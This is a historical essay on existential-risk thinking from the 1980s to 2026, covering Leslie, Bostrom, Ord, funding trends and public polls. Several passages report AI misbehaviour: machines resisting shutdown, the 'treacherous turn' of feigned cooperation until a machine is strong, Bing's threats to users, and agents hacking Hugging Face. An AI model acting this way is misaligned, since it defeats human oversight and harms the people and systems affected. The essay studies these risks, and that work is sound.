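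If the argument works, it also lowers the expected number of future people, and so the expected loss from extinction. Someone who began by thinking the two totals equally likely would expect about 100 trillion more people before the update and about 340 billion after it.

The strongest reply is that a person's existence is evidence too. If a thousand times as many people ever live, any particular person has a thousand times as many chances to be one of them. Finding oneself alive therefore favours the larger total by a factor of a thousand. This exactly cancels the effect of birth order, so the odds return to their original values and we can't learn anything about the future from the table.

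This reply implies that people should favour any theory on which more people exist. If one theory of the universe implied a trillion times as many inhabitants as another, philosophers could declare the first almost certainly true without waiting for an experiment, which seems absurd.

Leslie defended his reasoning with a story about emeralds. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. A recipient who doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, because most recipients live then. That seems right, but both groups in the story definitely exist at some time, whereas the doomsday argument is partly a dispute about whether the large later group will ever exist. Leslie conceded that the argument is weaker if the future is not yet fixed. Since it depends on counting people who may never exist as if their existence were settled,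 it is a poor basis for pessimism.

### Leslie's list of threats

Leslie built a much broader book around the argument. *The End of the World* (1996) surveys nuclear and biological war, ozone loss, climate change, disease, asteroids, exploding stars, nanotechnology, computers that might replace people, and physics experiments that could destroy the earth. Leslie put the chance of humanity dying out within five centuries at about 30%, a considered guess rather than a calculated figure.

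Beard and Torres credit Isaac Asimov, the biochemist and science-fiction writer, with the first book-length non-fiction survey of many dangers together, *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). It covered catastrophes from the end of the universe to the collapse of civilisation. Leslie later concentrated on human extinction and also asked why it would be bad.

Covering such different dangers in one book made it possible to compare an asteroid with a laboratory accident, two subjects whose specialists had little reason to talk to each other. But it also meant that a famine killing a billion people would count mainly as a possible step towards extinction. Leslie also included some moral philosophies among the threats. One was the view that only reducing suffering matters, which could make painless extinction look desirable. Another was the belief that nobody has a duty to keep the human race going,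 because people who held it might not try very hard to prevent the other disasters.

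## The founding of a research field, 1986 to 2008

By 1996, most of what a general study of extinction needed was in print. Parfit and Sagan had argued that the end of humanity would be far worse than any smaller disaster, and Leslie had surveyed the possible causes in one book. But hardly anyone studied these dangers together for a living. Bostrom (2002) still complained in *Existential Risks* that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks.

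### Why the field started so late

Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that people discussed extinction "under the banner of nuclear war" during the Cold War because that risk dominated the others, and that the discussion faded when the risk shrank.

Much of the writing on human extinction in the 1980s was tied to concern about nuclear war. Sagan counted future people in an article about nuclear winter, two of the three outcomes Parfit compared were nuclear wars, and McMahan discussed future generations in an argument about deterrence. Beard and Torres report that the philosopher John Somerville founded a society in 1983 to prevent "nuclear omnicide", the killing of everyone in a nuclear war.

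But Asimov published his survey of many catastrophes in 1979, in the middle of the Cold War, and Jonas's rule of the same year covered any technology. Neither book led to a field, and the end of the Cold War didn't produce one straight away. The Bulletin moved the Doomsday Clock back to 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, and another decade passed before Bostrom's paper. Ord's explanation helps to show why people didn't treat extinction as a general subject before 1991, but not why they began to around 2002.

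Bostrom thought people had neglected the subject partly because many of the gravest risks would come from future technologies they had only recently begun to understand. Transhumanists took those technologies more seriously than almost anyone else. The engineer Eric Drexler had described nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and he helped start the Foresight Institute in California to prepare for it. Bostrom explained in the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that his paper began as a talk at one of its gatherings.

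### The intelligence explosion

Worries about machines were much older. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early warnings (lukeprog, 2012), reports that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and eventually take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, suggested how this might happen. Good (1962) reasoned that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one to match a human baby, at many times the cost. He thought a little more money would get them to "the baby Newton", which they could educate and ask to design a better machine.

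Good gave the argument its best-known form in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

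"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the outcome depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose a machine needs twelve months to design a successor that works twice as fast. If each later design takes the same amount of work, the next will be ready in six months, the one after that in three, and the whole endless series will fit into two years. If each design takes twice as much work as the last, every step takes twelve months, so the machines still double in speed each year but there is no explosion. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which starts from Good's paragraph, treats the rate of return on such improvements as an open problem.

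Good was hopeful at first. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good thought people would probably build one before 2000. In 1970 he called for an association to study the dangers, hoping that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He warned that cutting off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators and pick older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs.

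The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequences. He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed that intelligent machines threatened human existence but wanted to build them anyway. He argued in 1988 that a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and that a more capable culture would have a better chance of surviving it.

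From 1991 people argued about these ideas on the mailing list of the Extropians, transhumanists who hoped that technology could hold off decay and death indefinitely. Bostrom joined in the 1990s, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school as a teenager and taught himself. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute to bring about superintelligence. His excitement later "turned to terror", Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy*. By 2001 Yudkowsky had written a long online text on how to give a machine goals that are friendly to people, and Bostrom's 2002 paper refers readers to it for a fuller analysis of the danger.

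### Joy's case for giving up research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the same forecasts seriously but drew the opposite conclusion from Moravec. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Joy argued in *Wired* in April 2000 that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might need only knowledge, and that their products might be able to copy themselves. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Schell had pointed out that nobody can unlearn how to build the bomb, and Joy hoped to stop this research before it produced similarly dangerous knowledge.

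Bostrom, who had discussed these questions with Joy, replied that people break bans. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, since a few violations do little harm, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned product copies itself. He proposed "differential technological development", or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as vaccines. He put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it would help with other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. The possibility that people could use extra years to learn how to make superintelligence safe weakens this argument, because a later arrival might then be less dangerous.

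Bostrom also thought that a coalition of states might have to attack a country that refused to control advanced nanotechnology, even if that country had not used force. Schell had warned that a government claiming to protect the human race could excuse almost anything. Bostrom said the intervention should be no greater than necessary, but did not explain who would check the claim that humanity was in danger.

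### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The 2002 paper sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover:

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Twenty years earlier, much of Schell's case that nuclear war could cause human extinction had rested on ozone loss. Governments had since agreed to phase out CFCs, and Bostrom used the thinning ozone layer as his example of a global danger that humanity could endure.

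He then divided existential disasters into four classes. He used the word "posthuman" for people to whom technology had given far longer lives and far greater abilities.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone releases an engineered virus |
| Crunch | People survive but never become posthuman | Civilisation collapses, and the survivors lack the easily mined coal and metal they need to rebuild it |
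| Shriek | A posthuman world realises only a tiny part of what would be desirable | One mind copied into a computer improves itself, takes over and imposes its own tastes |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition favours minds that never play and may not even be conscious |

Three of the four classes make sense only to someone who expects or wants a posthuman future. If people lived in peace and comfort for a million years but never found a way to enhance themselves, Bostrom would count this as a crunch, under the heading "technological arrest", though someone who doesn't share his hopes could reasonably call it a success.

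He listed the bangs roughly in order of probability, though only as a starting point for discussion. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and then the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Badly programmed superintelligence came only fourth in the field's founding paper, just ahead of engineered diseases. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Superintelligence with faulty goals also appears among the shrieks.

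Bostrom counted nuclear war as an existential risk because nobody could be sure that it wouldn't exterminate humanity. Schell had started from the same uncertainty. Bostrom referred to the large existing literature on how to prevent nuclear war, and said he had "nothing to add" to it.

Ecological dangers ranked much lower. Runaway global warming was last of the eleven bangs, and he left out air pollution and the loss of biodiversity as too unlikely to cause extinction. Resource depletion and ecological destruction came first among the crunches, but he thought crunches much less likely than bangs and didn't want them to dominate people's thinking. He ranked each danger by how likely it was to destroy humanity, so a drought that helped to start a nuclear war would count only as a nuclear war.

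Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and didn't calculate it from the separate risks.

Bostrom's moral rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Unlike the rules of Jonas and Schell, it can be applied when every choice carries some risk of extinction, because it means picking the choice with the lowest risk.

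The rule's drawback is that it treats all "okay" outcomes as equal. It favors a policy that cuts the chance of existential disaster from 10% to 9% over one that prevents a billion deaths but leaves that chance at 10%. Bostrom admitted that there are other moral aims and that the rule isn't absolute. Even so, it keeps the all-or-nothing framing of the 1950s, though the dividing line is now whether humanity can recover from a disaster.

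### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Beard and Torres give the totals:

| | Biological people | Minds simulated on computers |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People or minds per star | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Lives per century | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |

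The larger figure assumes that future engineers could use a star's energy to run 10⁴² computing operations a second, and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷. A century has about three billion seconds, so even under the smaller figure, each second of delay would mean some 30 trillion fewer lives. At that rate, about 16 seconds of delay would equal Sagan's total of 500 trillion future people over ten million years on earth.

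Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total. Lowering the chance of an existential disaster by one percentage point preserves as much in expectation, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of up to ten million years to achieve it. The result holds for every column of the table, since the number of lives per century affects the loss from delay and the gain from safety equally.

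The calculation depends on settlement being possible, on the lives being good, and on value adding up without limit. Its larger total also assumes that simulated minds matter as much as people. Narveson would reject the calculation because he denied any duty to create happy people. The calculation also treats a failure to settle other planets as an enormous loss, a view that McMahan's example of the second planet had made look doubtful.

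The preference for safety over speed can also weaken if the people alive now count for more. Bostrom had pointed out in 2002 that if a desirable future must include most of them, even a perfectly smooth transition to posthuman life eighty years later would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead.

### What the founders took from earlier writers

The references in Bostrom's 2002 paper are the best evidence of the field's origins, and they suggest that it grew more out of transhumanism than out of nuclear and ecological thought. The 104 references include Drexler, Moravec, Vinge, Joy, Yudkowsky and a list of frequently asked questions about transhumanism, but not Schell, Carson, Sagan, Parfit or Good. Bostrom's sources on nuclear war include Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban crisis, Schelling's book on strategy, the film *Dr. Strangelove* and the novel *On the Beach*. He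 cites nothing in the passages on runaway warming and ecological destruction. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he published the paper in a journal formerly called the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

Bostrom also made no use of the German philosophers who had written about the bomb. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory*, criticizes the field for using the word "existential" without engaging with existential philosophy. In that tradition, mortality is part of what gives a life its meaning, whereas Bostrom treated it as a problem for technology to solve.

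A paper's references may not show indirect influence. Bostrom cited Leslie several times and thanked him for comments, and Leslie's book had covered nuclear war and ozone loss. Bostrom also borrowed from nuclear strategy when he argued that two rivals with nanotechnology would each have a reason to strike first. Beard and Torres add that the early researchers largely adopted the step-by-step method of the scientists who had warned about nuclear war.

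Writing about intelligent machines also had links to the bomb. John von Neumann, who helped design the first atomic weapons, said in 1949 that machines that build other machines have a critical size. Each generation is simpler than the last below that size, but above it the process can become "explosive", which closely resembles the physics of a chain reaction. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the superpowers race to build superintelligent computers, and one takes over the planet.

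These links give some support to Zimmer's claim that nuclear fears and the fear of superintelligence share a background in cybernetics. They don't support the connection he most needs to establish, between ecology and superintelligence. Nothing in Bostrom's paper suggests that reading ecologists led him to worry about AI.

The astronomer Martin Rees was closer to the older tradition. His *Our Final Century* (2003) covers AI, biological weapons, nanotechnology and risky physics experiments, but he wrote it as a scientist's warning to the public and named a chapter after the Doomsday Clock. He gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres see little scientific value in the number, though it brought the subject a lot of attention. It also isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimates, since Leslie's 30% was for extinction within five centuries. Twenty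 years later, in his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), Rees placed the misuse of biotechnology by small groups beside climate change and the loss of species.

### An institute at Oxford

In 2005 James Martin, who had made his money in computing, gave Oxford University more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, enough to employ a few people for three years. One of Bostrom's earliest hires was Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and fellow Extropian. Ord and Drexler joined later. For a while Bostrom and Sandberg lodged in Parfit's house.

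Ough says the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years, rather than on AI, including an EU-funded project on improving people's mental abilities. In 2008 catastrophic risk was one of its four research programmes, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. That year Bostrom and Ćirković published a collection of essays on the subject, with a foreword by Rees. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, blaming "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's philosophy faculty.

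### The 2008 survey

The institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008 and asked the participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

| Threat | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
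| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The participants' median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. AI tied as the most likely cause, at five times the figure for nuclear war, which Bostrom had ranked above AI in 2002. But the participants thought AI much less likely than nuclear war to kill a million people. In EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom ranked nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and pandemics high among the nearer threats.

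The gap between the median estimates for extinction and for a billion deaths also varies widely by risk. The extinction estimate is a tenth of the other for nuclear war and a hundredth for a natural pandemic, but for AI the two are equal. Medians for separate questions don't show what any one person believed, but the group seems to have expected that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Russell described a war with hydrogen bombs in the same way in 1954.

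Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which could have pushed the medians up, because some people may have left a blank to mean zero. They didn't say how many people took part. Bostrom later conceded in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that the group might not represent expert opinion more widely. The participants had chosen to spend several days discussing catastrophes, at a meeting where Yudkowsky was one of the first speakers, and few of them can have known much about all eight threats.

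The questionnaire also left out climate change and ecological damage, although the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) included a lecture on disasters and ecological diversity. Several participants added climate disasters or ecological collapse in the space for other risks, but nobody asked them for a probability.

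## How AI became the leading concern, 2009 to 2026

In a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference, AI tied for first among possible causes of human extinction. Few people outside that circle had thought about the subject, and almost nobody funded work on it. By 2026 a single donor expected to commit more than a billion dollars a year to AI safety, and the Secretary-General of the United Nations wanted governments to agree on how to manage AI's risks. People in the field argued for putting AI first before most of the money arrived. The public took notice much later, and it isn't clear that most people would put AI first even now.

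### A test for choosing causes

In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away at least a tenth of their income. It became one of the first organisations of the effective altruism movement. The founders began with poverty and disease, where researchers can run trials to measure how much good a charity does per dollar. No one can run such a trial on efforts to prevent nuclear war, so the movement needed a rougher way to compare causes.

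The movement adopted a three-part test for comparing problems. Giving What We Can defines scale as how good it would be to solve a problem, neglectedness as whether the problem is getting the response it deserves, and tractability as whether there are ways to make progress. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, ranks problems by what extra work would achieve "on the margin", given what everyone else already does (*Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, 2024). A problem can therefore rank high without being the worst or the most likely disaster.

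In 2017 80,000 Hours redefined tractability as the share of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources spent on it. With that definition, the three parts multiply into a single number:

benefit of extra money = size of the risk × share removed by doubling the spending × (extra money ÷ current spending)

The table below shows this calculation for an extra $10 million. The risks are Ord's 2020 estimates. The spending figures for climate change and nuclear war come from 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* and *Nuclear weapons problem profile*. The figure for AI is what the largest donor committed in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The 1% in the fourth row is an assumption.

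| | Climate change | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe in a century | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Current spending per year | $640 billion | $1 billion | $351 million |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 0.0016% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling the spending | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | 1 in 6.4 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 35,000 |

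In the table, AI scores nearly 300 times higher than nuclear war, which scores 640 times higher than climate change. Climate change ranks last only because it already receives so much money. AI ranks above nuclear war mostly because Ord thinks the risk from AI is a hundred times larger. The AI spending figure leaves out other donors, governments and the companies' own safety teams, so AI is less neglected than the table suggests.

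Neglectedness was a stronger reason to prioritize AI in the mid-2010s, when work on AI safety probably received less than $10 million a year. In 2026 Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit over $1 billion, about as much as 80,000 Hours thinks the world spends on nuclear security. On those figures, AI is no more neglected than nuclear war, so the case for ranking it higher depends entirely on Ord's estimate.

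Some effective altruists object that spending is a poor measure of neglect. If preventing dangerous warming would take trillions of dollars a year, a world that spends $640 billion is still neglecting the problem. The shortfall is a good reason for society to spend more, but the test is meant to identify where one more dollar would do the most good, and a large shortfall isn't enough to show that.

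The categories also overlap. Commenters on the nuclear profile pointed out that an AI catastrophe would probably kill people through something else, such as a pandemic, a war or a failure of the food supply. A broader category always contains at least as much risk as a narrower one within it. One commenter noted that computers therefore pose more risk than AI, and subatomic particles more than computers, though nobody concludes that donors should work on particles.

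The estimates don't always agree either. *Nuclear weapons problem profile* puts the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01% over the next century, a tenth of Ord's figure. According to a comment on the *Climate change problem profile*, 80,000 Hours guesses there that climate change adds something like 1 in 1,000 by making other dangers worse. 80,000 Hours also considers nuclear war more than ten times as likely as climate change to cause extinction. These three statements can't all be right, since the first two make climate change the larger risk.

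### Bostrom's case against the machine

The test could put AI first only if someone showed that the risk was large. The most influential attempt was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which started from Good's intelligence explosion and explained why the resulting machine might destroy humanity without anyone intending it. The main argument has five steps:

1. Once machines are good enough at designing machines, they may become far more intelligent than people, possibly within days and possibly over decades.
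2. A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at reaching goals, and a machine can have that skill without sharing human values.
3. Some intermediate aims help with nearly every goal. A machine will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires more resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.
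4. A machine that gets far enough ahead of everyone else could take control of the world.
5. If its goal leaves out things that people care about, it will then sacrifice those things.

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that manages a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the earth into paperclips, and then ever larger parts of the universe.

Bostrom also explained why testing might not reveal the danger. A machine that is still weak has a reason to behave well, because people would otherwise switch it off or change its goal. It might cooperate only until it was strong enough to stop, a change he called a "treacherous turn".

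This makes the theory hard to refute, since a safe machine and a patient, hostile one would look the same from outside. To test it, researchers would have to inspect a machine's internal workings or catch weaker machines deceiving people clumsily. The second step shows only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, not that the methods engineers use would give it any.

Within weeks of the book's publication in Britain, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

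### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave a simple ranking of the dangers, which *Superintelligence* had not done. His estimates for the next hundred years were 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He put the total at about 1 in 6, so AI accounted for more than half. The total is close to the 19% in the 2008 survey, but the risk from AI was five times that from nuclear war in the survey and a hundred times in Ord's estimates.

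In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord explained the figure for AI as the product of two guesses: an even chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a one-in-five chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. The first guess now looks low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2023 AI researchers gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and that forecasts have moved much earlier since. If such AI were certain to arrive and the second guess stayed the same, the risk would be one in five. There is much less evidence for the second guess.

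Ord had a different kind of reason for his low estimate of the risk from nuclear war. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he explained that scientists have studied nuclear war for decades and know of no way that today's arsenals would kill everyone. Research has also lowered the estimated risk from climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used to say that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, but it now says 2.5 to 4°C, so the most extreme warming looks less likely.

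Nobody has narrowed the possibilities for AI in the same way, so part of the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 may reflect how well scientists understand each danger. There is also good reason to expect a real difference, because a hostile superintelligence, unlike soot, might look for survivors and could adapt when people tried to stop it.

Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective, since he meant them to show only "the right order of magnitude". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, adds that people may anchor on them too strongly. *Extinction of the human species* notes that the philosopher David Thorstad considers the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that since he wrote the book, the risk from climate change had fallen and the nuclear risk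 had risen, while the risks from pandemics and AI had no clear direction. He said that none of these risks had changed enough to alter his rounded estimates.

Anyone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 can rank AI first without counting future generations. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 10% chance of it would mean an expected 800 million deaths among people now alive. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of some kind of nuclear war within a century at 20 to 50%. If such a war killed 100 million people on average, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected toll would be 20 to 50 million. If the risk from AI were 1 in 1,000, its expected toll would be 8 million, lower than that of nuclear war. The dispute over priorities is therefore largely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and only partly about longtermism.

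### New institutes and a very large donor

In 2012 Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its researchers have studied biological and environmental risks, societal collapse and AI. Tallinn also helped start the Future of Life Institute near Boston in 2014, with Tegmark and others. In January 2015 the institute published an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, and Musk gave it $10 million for research grants.

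Much larger sums came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It made AI risk a major priority in 2016. Its recent commitments to the two dangers at the top of Ord's list were, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
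| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 so far |

These figures come from Coefficient Giving, which committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The donor still spends heavily on other causes. It directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), so AI received about a third. For 2026 it set aside $175 million for global health charities that GiveWell recommends, and later raised this to $1 billion, about as much as it expected to spend on AI.

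In 2026 EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. It started a Transformative AI Fund, which for now supports nuclear and biosecurity projects only if they also involve AI. EA Funds said it saw fewer opportunities in those areas and had little expertise in them.

### The decline of nuclear philanthropy

Nuclear philanthropy was in decline long before donors took an interest in AI. According to *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025), 75 foundations were making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Some donors thought arms control had stalled, while others moved on to terrorism and civil wars after the Cold War.

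The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago remained, and provided about 45% of the field's philanthropic money. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* describes a programme that spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020, mainly to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate the stockpiles. An evaluation found that the grants had reduced nuclear danger, but the board decided that it no longer had a "line of sight" to its goal. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million in grants. As the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* explains, the foundation had given itself until 2025 to reach its goal, which was extremely ambitious when nine countries had nuclear weapons and several were building more.

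A 2024 post by an effective altruist, *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, reports that annual philanthropic funding for nuclear security fell from $50 million to $30 million. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) had expected a gap of only about $5 million a year because new donors were arriving.

Some of those new donors had close ties to effective altruism. Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge joined a $10.2 million consortium that the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, set up in 2025. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and gave out $5.4 million, although its members had found promising proposals worth more than $68 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. This gap suggests that the field still had useful work to do.

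Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It has given about $180 million since 1983, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). Coefficient Giving committed almost twice that to AI in one month. But philanthropy is only a small part of the effort to prevent nuclear war. The US government spends about $2.3 billion a year on arms control, safeguards and similar civilian work (Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*). It also plans to spend about $946 billion on its nuclear forces over a decade.

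### From AlphaGo to the extinction statement

Bostrom finished *Superintelligence* just as AI began to improve quickly. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Programs like AlphaGo fitted Bostrom's picture fairly well, because they had one goal, winning, and pursued it against any opponent.

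ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a different kind of system, a language model that learned by predicting text and didn't necessarily have goals in the world. It was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it also contained a lot of information about what people value. Ord thought this changed the problem from telling machines about ethics to "making them care". He also thought the classical danger didn't directly apply to language models, though he expected people to build powerful agents out of them.

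In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Ord described the chatbot as simulating a vengeful character rather than seeking revenge. He was more worried that Microsoft and Google were now racing to release products, which would make it harder for cautious researchers to slow down.

In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month, he and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had organised. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too.

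Like the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the statement relied heavily on who had signed it. It put AI next to two dangers that governments already took seriously and left out climate change. It gave no probability or mechanism, which made agreement easier, since someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign beside someone who thought it was 50%.

Governments responded within months. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes. Ord called the change in political opinion over these 16 months "amazing". But by January 2026, Donald Trump's administration had revoked Biden's order and made winning a race with China its priority.

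### Capabilities and incidents in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Ord suggested that language models might level off near human ability, because they learned from human writing. Progress since then counts against this. AI agents now play a crucial part in engineering new AI systems. Rendall and colleagues think this may be the early stage of an intelligence explosion. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research".

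As Ord had expected, people built powerful agents out of language models. Over several days in 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, helped investigate the hack independently, according to Coefficient Giving.

The hack fits Bostrom's picture better than Bing's threats did, because the agents acted on real systems over several days. The hack alone isn't evidence of a treacherous turn, which would require agents that had behaved well only because they were too weak to do otherwise.

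Coefficient Giving then began spending faster, citing rapid progress in AI, the growing revenue of AI companies and the chance that AI would transform the world within a few years. People who worked on nuclear weapons also turned their attention to AI. In July 2026 Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball argues that the two dangers "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation", because AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide and lead them to trust output that sounds confident but is wrong.

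### What the public fears

The public has ranked extinction risks very differently from the field. In June 2023, days after the extinction statement, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and climate change second with 27%. Only 4% chose AI, fewer than chose an asteroid or a pandemic. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of young people worry that climate change has doomed humanity, although the organization itself thinks climate change almost certainly won't cause extinction directly.

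The 2023 poll is more than three years old, and concern about AI has probably grown relative to other risks since then, because people have seen much more of it. Repeating the question would be the simplest way to find out. Asking only about AI wouldn't be enough, because someone who is very concerned about AI may be even more concerned about nuclear war.

Older institutions still treat AI as one danger among several. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been. The board considers nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats along with AI. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. In the technology section of *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board worried mainly that AI might distort decisions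 about nuclear weapons, help someone design a new pathogen, and spread so much false information that societies could no longer deal with other dangers. The section also covers weapons in space and an American plan for missile defence, but it doesn't discuss a superintelligence escaping human control.

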